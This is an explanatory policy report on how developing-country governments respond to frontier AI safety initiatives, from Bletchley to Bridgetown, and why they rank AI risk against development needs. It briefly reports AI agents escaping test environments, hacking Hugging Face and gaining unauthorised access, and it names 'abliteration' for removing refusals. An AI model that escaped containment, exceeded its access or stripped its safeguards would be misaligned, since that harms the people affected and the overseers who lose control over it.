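# Why developing-country governments resist or reframe frontier AI safety agendas

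## What are governments being asked to agree to?

Frontier AI safety is the field of policy and research on the most serious dangers of the most capable AI models. Since 2023, a group of mostly wealthy governments, several of the companies that build those models and, more recently, the UN Secretary-General have asked the world's states to support international rules for these models. Developing-country governments have seldom simply accepted or refused. Many have asked for computing power, money or a vote in return, some have objected to putting risk first, and a few have wanted stricter rules than the sponsors proposed. To judge these responses, one has to know what the sponsors asked for, and their requests differ a good deal.

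### Terms and risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The usual wording comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A model that counts as frontier this year drops out of the category when better ones appear, even though it is no less capable. A government that signs a text about frontier AI is therefore agreeing to rules on a set of models that will change every few months.

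Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run with enough compute. Its publisher cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. A hosted model stays on its owner's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the owner can cut a customer off.

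Here, "developing countries" means the low- and middle-income states that mostly negotiate together in the G77, a UN group that 77 states founded in 1964 and that now has more than 130 members. China often joins its positions. Membership follows diplomatic history more than income, so a sponsor's count of G77 signatures can include wealthy members such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The agenda targets two dangers. One is misuse, in which someone uses a model to get expert help in making a pathogen, or to find and exploit software weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. The other is loss of human control, in which a model acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. According to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that either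 could cause catastrophic harm. There is already some evidence on both. Governments that signed a joint appeal in September 2026 pointed to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Evidence for the biological danger comes more from forecasts and laboratory tests than from known attacks.

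### Six requests, from Bletchley to Manchester

| Request | Who asks | Of whom | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain, as summit host | Governments at the summit | Political declaration |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Frontier AI companies | Voluntary |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Finland and Norway | Companies, governments, UN members | Open appeal |
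| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Governments and companies | Political declaration |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | UN Secretary-General | All UN member states | Proposal for talks |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain, as next G20 president | G20 members | No agreed text yet |

None of the six creates a legal duty, which is normal for the field. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, describes international responses to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". It also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the members of the G7, a club of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Many governments have therefore had to decide whether to join initiatives that others had already written.

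Twenty-eight countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. It placed no immediate obligations on them. The signatories resolved to cooperate on identifying and understanding frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate". They also agreed to build risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ, and to support an international research network. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. In the one passage on developing countries, they welcomed policies that could help these countries with capacity building, meaning the skills, institutions, data and infrastructure to use or regulate AI, but did not promise to fund it.

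At the 2024 Seoul summit, the main commitments came from companies. Sixteen of them accepted the "voluntary commitments" in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is held in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets the thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explains how the company would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in any of the six documents, but it is subject to very little outside control, because each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies.

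In the Seoul text, the companies undertook to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their "home governments", and to share with them details too sensitive to publish. A home government is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. The United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had at least one company among the first sixteen. Kenya and Bangladesh had none, so their governments see only what the companies choose to publish, unless a company decides to count them as trusted. In a separate document from the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

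On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal with leaders of about twenty countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Although this request is addressed to companies, testing becomes mandatory only when a government legislates for it. The leaders want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, led with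 the compulsory tests and the possible oversight body. The leaders also wrote that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a point nobody had made so directly at Bletchley.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies, though two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron gave the count as 18 leaders and 11 companies. In the text, policy makers and developers "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and to systems for reporting incidents and raising early alarms. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities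 set or recognise. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.

The Paris Call says developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but it contains no deadline, no common limit on risk and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth. Macron seems to want more from it. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica. If large economies adopted that condition, the Call would have commercial force despite having no legal force, and it would affect governments that had never signed it.

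At a summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on an AI risk-management framework, according to the UN's account. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop one within a year, and the AFP story in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. Both versions are probably right, with talks to start now and finish in a year. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight, and support so that every country can put the rest into practice. His list makes this support part of the framework, whereas the Bletchley signatories had only welcomed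 it.

A Secretary-General can make proposals but cannot oblige governments to accept them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. World leaders are at least already familiar with the subject. At the General Assembly's 2026 high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

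A week after Bridgetown, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. There is no treaty text, and the AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards that would specify what the guardrails require. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which may be the most concrete part of the proposal for a government with no testers of its own. The G20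 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union, but most G77 states have no seat of their own.

### The two UN bodies

Alongside these appeals, the UN has created two standing bodies. The General Assembly set their terms in an August 2025 resolution. Both bodies cover only civilian AI, and neither can make rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres traced the panel to the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024. Its job is to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to write a yearly summary that is useful to policy makers without telling them what to do. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. At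 the launch of their preliminary report, Guterres described the panel's purpose as closing the "AI knowledge gap" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel could give a ministry that employs no AI scientists a source of advice that doesn't come from a company or a rival state.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society compare approaches and discuss cooperation. It ends with a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. Guterres opened the first session in Geneva in July 2026 by calling AI an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion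 on AI before.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay co-led the Dialogue's work on safety and think the panel and the Dialogue are poorly connected. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they report that 170 countries attended but complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks. They want a formal channel for bringing the panel's evidence into the Dialogue before it meets again in May, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

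### Four kinds of request

For a developing country, the frontier AI safety agenda contains four different requests, though sponsors tend to present them as a single package. A government can sensibly accept one and refuse another.

The least demanding request is to endorse a principle, for example that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. At first, this takes little more than some diplomatic time. But it may limit governments later, because a principle sets the subject of the next negotiation. Governments that accept loss of control as the main problem may find it harder to put access or jobs at the top of the agenda. Macron's remark about markets also suggests that a principle can become a firmer requirement without another vote.

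Regulating AI at home takes money and staff. To carry out the Paris Call, a state would need an authority able to set or recognise safety standards, channels for incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and clear law on who pays for large-scale damage. Much of this would have little effect in a country with no frontier developer. A rule requiring testing before release does nothing if every release happens abroad, unless the country can refuse entry to untested models or rely on someone else's tests. Such a country would benefit most from cross-border liability and access to other people's evaluations. The Paris signatories only recognised a need for clearer liability law, including where harm crosses borders. They went further on evaluations, agreeing to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools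 and stress-test results.

The six documents' sponsors never openly ask developing countries to accept limits on access to models or chips, but such limits arise as side effects. A company that withholds a model to keep its Seoul promise also withholds it from foreign customers. The Paris signatories acknowledged both the risk from "abliteration", a technique for editing out a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they did not say how to reconcile the two. If no technical fix holds once the weights are public, the strict response is to stop publishing the weights of the most capable models. That would remove the form of access that depends least on a foreign supplier's continuing goodwill. The main limits on chips come instead from export controls, a state's legal restrictions on supplying goods,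 software or services to foreigners, and the exporting state decides on those alone.

Another proposal is to slow frontier AI development. According to Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for this in September 2026, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Guterres came close to the same position in Bridgetown when he said that AI models' evolution "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Governments have no text to sign on this, and the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call give developers a way to stop but do not require them to use it.

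A country that trains no frontier models could agree to a slowdown without giving up anything it does today. It would wait longer for better and cheaper tools in health, schooling or farming, but it would have more time to prepare for the risks. The harder issue is which developers the slowdown would cover. Late entrants would have a chance to catch up if the limit applied only to today's leaders, but a cap on every developer that reaches a given level of capability would keep those leaders ahead for as long as it lasted.

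## How have developing-country governments answered so far?

The call to slow frontier AI reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. France convened the session as the Council's president. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the Council had never before met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

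Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Council that frontier AI posed three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that states start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

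That week produced the fullest record so far of what developing-country governments want. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 General Assembly statements, compared with five statements four years earlier. The answers fall roughly into four kinds. Most speeches mix several themes, so the table groups each government by the demand its speaker pressed hardest.

| Kind of answer | Government and speaker | Main demand, September 2026 | Signed Bletchley in 2023? |
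| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal of a risk-first approach | Nigeria, Vice-President Kashim Shettima | Use AI for development and don't give in to fear of it | Yes |
| Refusal of a risk-first approach | Argentina, President Javier Milei | No regulation in advance | No |
| Conditional support | Pakistan, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar | Pace the frontier only through forums open to every state | No |
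| Reframing | India, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar | Each nation's right to build its own models | Yes |
| Reframing | Bangladesh, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | No |
| Reframing | DR Congo, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka | A capacity-building fund and a role in writing standards | No |
| Stronger rules | Türkiye, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | A UN convention on AI | Yes |
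| Stronger rules | Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley | Rules that every state has helped to shape | No |

Nigeria, India and Türkiye, the three Bletchley signatories in the table, gave three different kinds of answer. Signing in 2023 had not led them to a common position three years later.

### Refusing to put risk first

"We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Shettima told the General Assembly, delivering Nigerian President Bola Tinubu's address. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes this as pushing back against a risk-first approach. That description is fair, but the argument around the sentence is milder. In the text published by the newspaper Premium Times (*Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026), Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can take a life in an attacker's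 hands and save one in a surgeon's. He attributes much of the anxiety about AI to growing distrust, and he invites the world to work with young Nigerians on useful applications. He does not object to testing or to any particular safety proposal. The speech is long and gives AI only two paragraphs, alongside topics such as Security Council seats, climate finance and debt.

The knife comparison works well for misuse but badly for loss of control, because a knife does not act against its owner's instructions. Bengio had told the Security Council a day earlier that some leading companies' AI systems had acted against instructions.

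Milei argued that letting governments control AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Jahangir and Hendrix report that he promised not to regulate preemptively and offered tax incentives, along with limited liability for companies operating with AI agents. His position is close to Washington's. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed concern about AI risk as a "hoax". The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". So governments of very different wealth refuse to put risk first, for different reasons. Tinubu wants foreign partners and describes public investment in broadband and research, while Milei wants the state not to interfere.

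### Supporting a slowdown on one condition

Of these governments, Pakistan came closest to accepting the most far-reaching proposal, a slowdown. Dar told the Security Council that humans must stay in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI systems' future capabilities. Governments have signed no text that goes that far. Dar added a condition, quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix, that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

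Gatekeeping is when a few states or firms use safety or security rules to decide who may build or use a technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Dar's argument that existing divides would worsen if a few actors set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held the others back, and that a safety agenda could become a means of exclusion. He also argued that because uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, "a handful of companies or capitals" could not decide alone how to manage it.

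Dar's condition, that decisions come from open forums with universal participation under the UN, is specific enough to test a proposal against. A limit that Washington and Beijing worked out between themselves would not meet it, however well founded the limit was. This could happen, because the two governments were already pursuing a narrow deal on AI incidents in the same week, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Dar also asked for equitable access and pointed to Pakistan's founding membership of China's new AI organisation, but his condition is about who makes the decisions.

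Pakistan was interested in AI rules before the argument over pacing began, and much of its interest is military. In September 2025 its government called for the UN Charter to govern AI, particularly in war, and warned that "AI must not become a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025). It returned to the Security Council in November 2026 to insist that humans keep control of nuclear decisions, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and borders a larger rival, so it would probably want human control even if it were offered cheap chips. These military concerns fall outside the civilian remit of the UN's new panel and Dialogue.

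### Moving the subject to access

India has the most developed version of this answer. On 22 September, a day after Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control, Jaishankar cautioned that AI must not create new divides, and India urged Global South countries to raise their concerns through their existing platforms (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026)). Four days later he told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", which he took to include developing its own models. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) describes national choice as central to his approach. If India asserted that right in a negotiation, it would be hard to reconcile with an international cap on capability.

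In the same speech, however, Jaishankar warned that misuse of AI could sharpen bias, and that a technology which had promised hope had also become a source of anxiety. That week he spoke about preparing for AI's consequences as well as using its opportunities (IANS, *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks*, 2026). George had made a similar argument to the Security Council on India's behalf a year before, saying that governance should address risks and build trust, promote innovation, and make the benefits accessible to all (*UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, 2025).

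India's order of priorities is clearer in its domestic policy. Informatics' *International eGov Update October 2025* (2025), from an Indian government magazine, lists seven principles for AI governance, among them "innovation over restraint". Safety shares seventh place with resilience and sustainability. In another UN statement, the Permanent Mission of India argued that bringing "compute, data, skills, and safety" to every country would close the AI divide. India was describing safety as something that countries lack, like chips, and want someone to supply. The sponsors of the Call for Control mostly treat it as a restraint on companies, though a laboratory that can test models would fit either description.

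Bangladesh and DR Congo both said the digital divide must not become an AI divide. Rahman then asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Suminwa backed the UN's Global Dialogue and a proposed capacity-building fund, and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to minerals. He wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules, and he wanted more beneficiation, the processing of ores before export.

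Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to a future in which the Global South becomes "a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. He also raised the issue of the water, energy and land that data centres use, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), a round-up of the speeches. Malaysia has a fast-growing data-centre industry, so it is already getting some of the investment that other countries ask for.

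These speeches contain two demands, a share of the resources and a say in decisions, and a sponsor could meet either without the other. Hasan's words suggest that investment alone would not satisfy Malaysia, while Bangladesh asks almost entirely for resources.

These governments do see danger in AI, and the danger they describe is dependence on a few foreign states and companies. Bengio's list of dangers at the Security Council also included concentration of power. Hasan spoke of the influence that a small number of private actors now have over how billions of people communicate, work and receive information. Loss of control gets much less room in the passages reporters chose from these speeches, although UN officials named control among the week's major issues.

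### Asking for more than the sponsors did

Erdoğan told the General Assembly that a common international legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention, which would bind the states that ratified it. None of the sponsors' six requests would create a legal duty, so on this point Türkiye asked for more than Britain, France or Finland did.

Mottley wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, argued that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere. He added that national legislation alone could not regulate a technology that crossed every border. That is true for a small state, which has no frontier company to legislate for.

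It is debatable how far the demand for stricter rules counts as a developing-country position. Türkiye is outside the G77 and belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. Barbados is in the G77, but the World Bank classes it as high-income. Belize, a middle-income country, fits better. This evidence suggests that the demand comes from governments that see themselves as vulnerable and unable to protect themselves alone, and few of the poorest states have made it as clearly.

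### New Delhi

India had shifted the summit agenda seven months before the September speeches. Britain called the first meeting in the series, at Bletchley, the AI Safety Summit. France hosted an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Safety falls under one of the seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration, which closed the five-day meeting. That pillar is secure and trusted AI, and the others are sharing AI resources more widely, economic growth and social good, AI for science, access for social empowerment, human capital, and resilient and efficient systems. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, a phrase broad enough to cover a biased loan-scoring program and an agent that escapes its test environment. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that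 they made no concrete commitments to regulate AI and pointed instead to several voluntary initiatives. Unlike the companies' promises at Seoul, the Declaration contains no risk thresholds and no commitment to withhold a dangerous model.

Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, had signed the New Delhi text when the organisers released it. Later tallies, which include international organisations, go as high as 91. The increase from the 28 countries at Bletchley can't all be credited to dropping frontier risk, because Britain invited a small group and India invited widely. The Bletchley text also imposed no obligations that might have kept governments away. The American signature is better evidence of what the support means. The United States rejects global governance of AI but was willing to endorse the New Delhi text, so signing it evidently committed governments to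 very little.

India did gain something from the breadth. The Permanent Mission of India now cites the Declaration at the UN as support for "development-oriented AI governance", with capacity building and full participation for the Global South. Guterres told the delegates that their discussions would feed into the Global Dialogue (Jayaraman, 2026, *UNSG António Guterres Calls for Global AI Fund and Inclusive Governance*). The summit series, which began with the dangers of a few models, had become a way for governments to bring the issue of access into the UN process.

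### Bridgetown

The Bridgetown summit of 23 November had "safety" in its title again, this time with a small developing state as co-host. The UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left out military uses, gave one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and planned no negotiated outcome. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said countries could use the risk-management framework that Guterres proposed there to build their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

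Mottley made the most specific demand of the day. An interviewer asked her whether Barbados should hold a "kill switch" to end its use of a frontier company's models in an emergency, and whether the company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She answered yes to both and said the buyer's ability to call a halt "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica).

Mottley wanted the power to shut a supplier out, whereas Dar had worried that others would shut Pakistan out. Her two demands, a condition of sale and liability, cover different cases. The condition could apply to a hosted model that Barbados buys, if the provider built a control that worked country by country. It could not stop an agent run from abroad, which is the more likely way for a bank to be hacked. Only liability would help there, and only after the damage. No seller can switch off a downloaded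 open-weight model. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could decline to sell there. The condition would be much harder to refuse if many buyers insisted on it together.

In September, Milei had offered to limit companies' liability in order to attract them, nearly the opposite of Mottley's demand that they be liable for more. No single rule on who pays for harm by AI agents could suit both leaders.

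Two other contributions gave developing countries a safety problem of their own to work on. The UN's scientific panel published a brief the day before the summit, showing that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. The panel's members saw value in countries testing models in their own languages. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Poor governments that want tests and response teams are asking for safety and development help at the same time, so the four kinds of answer overlap in practice.

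### Who has taken part

The number of states behind each text or meeting varies enormously.

| Text or meeting | Subject | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024, on a US draft | Safe AI for sustainable development | Adopted without a vote, more than 120 co-sponsors |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024, on a Chinese draft | Capacity building | Adopted without a vote, more than 140 co-sponsors |
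| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier risk | 28 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Shared benefits, with safety as one pillar | 86 on release |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | AI governance in general | 170 attended |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Testing and oversight of frontier models | 22 at launch, 32 by 20 November |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation and incident reporting | 18 by 23 November |

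Seven low- or middle-income members of the G77 signed the Bletchley Declaration: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Four richer members also signed (Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), as did China. Rwanda was the only low-income country to sign.

Any government may join the Call for Control, so its number of signatories is more informative than Bletchley's. That number grew by nearly half in two months. But even if every signatory except Finland and Norway belonged to the G77, less than a quarter of the group would have signed. The actual share must be smaller, because the signatories include other European states. By the same calculation, fewer than 14 per cent of G77 members can have joined the Paris Call. Both texts are very new, and some governments may still be deciding.

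By comparison, the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 won wide support almost at once. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China drafted the second, on capacity building. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. Many developing countries will evidently endorse AI texts when the subject is development and every state has a seat. The resolutions met both conditions, so their support does not show which condition matters more.

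Older counts point the same way but should be read with care. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI counted 118 states, most of them in the developing world, that were outside all seven main AI initiatives. But one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which other states could not join, and Bletchley was by invitation, so the count largely reflects who was invited. Incomplete participation is also common well beyond the poorest states. Only six of the 40 countries surveyed for the 2025 Global Index for AI Safety had signed all five of the instruments it tracked.

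Guterres counted 111 countries at the July 2026 Geneva Dialogue, about two-thirds of those attending, as newcomers to AI talks. He presumably meant talks devoted to AI governance, since every UN member had been entitled to take part when the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions in 2024. Read that way, his figure fits the advisory body's count quite well, and the Dialogue was the first time anyone had asked most of these governments about AI governance.

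### What speeches and signatures can show

Nigeria shows how hard it is to infer a government's position from a single official statement. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. On the eve of Tinubu's "paranoia" address, Kashifu Inuwa, the head of its information technology agency, urged world leaders to take a more inclusive approach so that AI would not deepen inequality (Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026)). Depending on which of these three statements one uses, Nigeria could be classed as supporting, refusing or reframing the safety agenda. The statements don't strictly contradict one another, but they come from different officials with different audiences, and a presidential speech to the General Assembly is partly for listeners at home. The officials who would negotiate or carry out a safety agreement may well sound more like Inuwa.

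Governments can also make speeches without acting on them. Jahangir and Hendrix quoted eleven of the 128 governments that raised AI, including Japan and South Korea. Their selection shows the range of opinion well, but it is weak evidence of how common each opinion is. Another 66 statements did not mention AI, which more likely reflects other priorities than opposition.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because a government may object to the text, may not have been invited, or may have nobody free to read the draft. A signature is also ambiguous evidence of support, as the American endorsement at New Delhi suggests. Better evidence would come from choices that require some sacrifice, such as funding a testing body, passing a liability law or turning down a cheap model that had failed a test. Very few governments anywhere have faced such a choice yet.

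Statements by the G77 as a bloc have a different weakness, which is that a text all members can accept is likely to avoid the questions on which they differ, including whether anyone should slow frontier AI down. In June 2026 Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China when the scientific panel's co-chairs met UN members. Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, aligned India with that statement and asked that the panel's work stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate that member states had agreed. A large group can usually unite on a procedural point like this. But Nigeria, Pakistan, India and Barbados, which all belong to the G77, each gave a different kind of answer in September.

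## Why do many of them rank frontier risks below other needs?

A government can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still decide that other things need its attention first. This explanation fits most of the September 2026 speeches better than disbelief does. Even Nigeria, which refused to give in to "paranoia", appealed for useful applications. An official in Abuja or Dhaka could argue that AI may make the country noticeably richer, that the harm it already does there comes mainly from how governments and companies use it, that it works badly in many local languages, and that the few people who could regulate it have plenty of other work.

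### Large gains, if a lot goes right

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by IMF staff, estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years if adoption is high, but only 0.4 per cent under today's conditions.

For each sector, they multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that use it, and the cost saving on each task. They add up the results, weighted by sector size, to get an overall productivity gain. They then assume that investment rises with productivity, which roughly doubles the effect on GDP.

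| Step in the estimate | Added to GDP over ten years (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity gain under today's conditions | 0.2 |
| Adoption reaches the levels of other emerging and advanced economies | 0.8 |
| AI raises productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| AI helps other sectors that economists now class as little exposed to it | 0.3 |
| Investment rises in step with productivity | 1.9 |
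| Total | 4.0 |

Nearly half of the 4 per cent is therefore investment that the model adds by assumption, and findings in the same study give reason to doubt that the money will come. Venture capital in Africa fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, and 84 per cent of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 78 per cent of firms report routine power cuts. Only 38 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024. The IMF staff mention a separate analysis in which knock-on effects, such as workers moving between sectors, reduce growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If that applied in full, it would take about a quarter off the total.

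The evidence for the farming step is stronger. Agriculture employs about half of the region's workers, and typical crop yields are only a quarter to a third of their potential. In one study, farmers who received AI-enabled advice by text message had 16.6 per cent higher yields and 23 per cent higher farm incomes over one season than a matched comparison group. Some of that difference may reflect which farmers used the service, since they were not assigned to it at random. But randomised trials of digital advice in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda also found yield gains of up to 15 per cent.

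*AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), Premier Media's reprint of a World Bank press release, says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. In the longer quotation in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, the comparison is about bringing medical, legal, educational and farming services to people who lack them, not about national income. The bank also said that AI could significantly boost growth before the end of the 2020s, which leaves governments about three years to close those gaps.

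Two months earlier, the World Bank's own economists had been more careful in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). They ran scenarios that gave rich and poor countries the same productivity gains, but called this assumption "especially optimistic" for the poorer ones. They found few studies of AI's effect on productivity in developing economies, and those mostly predict much smaller gains than in rich countries.

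Even so, a finance minister could reasonably put adoption first given these numbers. By 2030, Sub-Saharan Africa will need up to 15 million new jobs a year for people entering the labour force. In a Kenyan study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, AI support for clinicians was associated with 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. And if the gap between 0.4 and 4 per cent depends largely on policy, as the IMF staff argue, a government should put its effort into policy.

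But very little of this requires a country to have its own frontier model. Schindler and colleagues say the region can benefit without being at the frontier, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says developing countries don't need to build "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models". The expected gains are a good reason to fund electricity before a frontier testing laboratory, but a much weaker reason to oppose testing in California or Hangzhou, unless a government fears it will lose access as a result of the tests.

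### Harms that a safe model can still do

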